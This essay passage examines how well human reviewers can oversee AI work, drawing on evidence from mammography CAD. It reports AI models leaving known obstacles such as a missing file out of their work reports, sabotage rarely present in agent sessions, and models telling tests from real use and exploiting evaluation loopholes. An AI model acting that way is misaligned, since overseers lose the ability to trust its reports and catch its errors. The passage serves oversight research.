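The finding that applies most directly to AI whose work is hard to judge is that people and AI systems tend to miss the same things. Readers missed many of the cancers that CAD missed, even when they had not seen its output. Shi's correlation of 0.41 shows the same tendency for people and language models. Training on human judgments could strengthen this tendency, because it doesn't penalize errors that people don't notice. Adding a second AI as a checker may help less than adding a person, since the two models' errors overlapped even more.

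Rare errors should also be a problem, possibly a worse one. If one agent session in 10,000 contained deliberate sabotage, someone who reviewed 50 sessions every working day would see about one case a year, far less often than a mammogram reader sees cancer. The models were wrong on about a third of Shi's questions, so catch rates may be higher there than in routine monitoring.

People may also assume that nothing went wrong when an AI's report on its own work mentions no problems. In November 2026, OpenAI found in two tests that its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles, such as a missing file, from their reports (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions.

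Suppose an agent has to analyse twelve monthly sales files and one is missing. If it reports a yearly total from the other eleven without mentioning the gap, the report contains nothing for a reviewer to question. The reviewer has to count the files to find the error, much as a radiologist has to search an unmarked mammogram. If reviewers prefer reports that mention no problems and don't count the files, training on their approval would reward such omissions, though nobody has shown that it caused the ones in OpenAI's models.

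### What is different about AI training?

In breast screening, biopsies and follow-up usually show whether a patient had cancer, so researchers could find that CAD did not help even though many radiologists liked it. The flaws in a bad research proposal or biased advice may never come to light in a similar way. Approval can then remain high for years without anyone learning how many errors got through.

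Scalable oversight researchers use a method called sandwiching, in which non-experts judge a task with an AI's help and the researchers check their answers against those of experts, which are treated as correct. This measures what share of errors the non-experts catch, but only on tasks that some people can already judge. Nobody can yet test directly whether a method still works on tasks that no expert can judge, and the available evidence isn't reassuring. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four games in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger. Debate did best of the methods tested.

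A language model's typical mistakes can also change with each new version, and developers now release new versions every few months. Reviewers who have learned how one model fails may look in the wrong places when they review the next. By contrast, a radiologist's experience stays useful for decades, because tumours do not start to look different once radiologists have learned to recognise them.

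The most important difference between mammography software and language models is what their training rewards. Developers train mammography software to find cancers, and a false alarm counts as an error even if a radiologist agrees with it. Language models are often trained on human approval. Radiologists had trouble catching the software's misses because some cancers are hard to see, whereas a language model's errors can be hard to see because training has removed the ones reviewers noticed. Catch rates from mammography may therefore overstate how often reviewers would catch the errors of AI trained on approval.

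Finally, unlike mammography software, a language model may behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that language models are able to tell tests from real use, and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, more often than before. Planting known errors still measures how attentive reviewers are, but a model that behaves well in tests may make errors in real use that look nothing like the planted ones.

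### Where checking is easier than doing the work

A weak judge can still supervise a stronger worker if checking the work is easier than producing it. For example, finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given 200-digit number is hard, but a computer can check a proposed pair instantly. Kenton's experiment provides some evidence that this also holds in AI training. The judge could solve only about 67% of the mathematics problems itself, but its approval helped train a model that solved almost 75%.

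Checking work is not always easier than doing it, though. One example is enough to prove that a program has a security hole, but showing that it has none can take longer than writing the program. Critics and debaters are most useful for showing that a hole exists, because they can point to it. To show that there are none, reviewers need a method that covers every case.

Machine-checked proofs are such a method. The author writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The check is as strict at the end of a long proof as at the start, and a persuasive explanation has no effect on it. In November 2026, Claude produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mathematicians can be confident in the result even if they have not yet understood the argument. The same technique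 can prove that software has a stated property, such as never reading memory it should not.

People still have to check that the statement being proved means what they intended. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list and states the requirement as "the output must be in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof that it does would be correct. The person must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. People make mistakes when checking statements too. In Kaufman's experiment, programmers recognised only 49% of incorrect assertions about code. But a statement can be a few lines long even when its proof is thousands, so reviewers can spend all their time on those few lines, and several people can check them separately.

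Many tasks that people struggle to judge have no formal statement to prove. Baig and colleagues give the examples of forecasting the risks of future AI systems and deciding whether a model is being deceptive, which requires attributing beliefs and intentions to it. A formal proof can't settle whether a model is deceptive until someone defines precisely what would count as deception.
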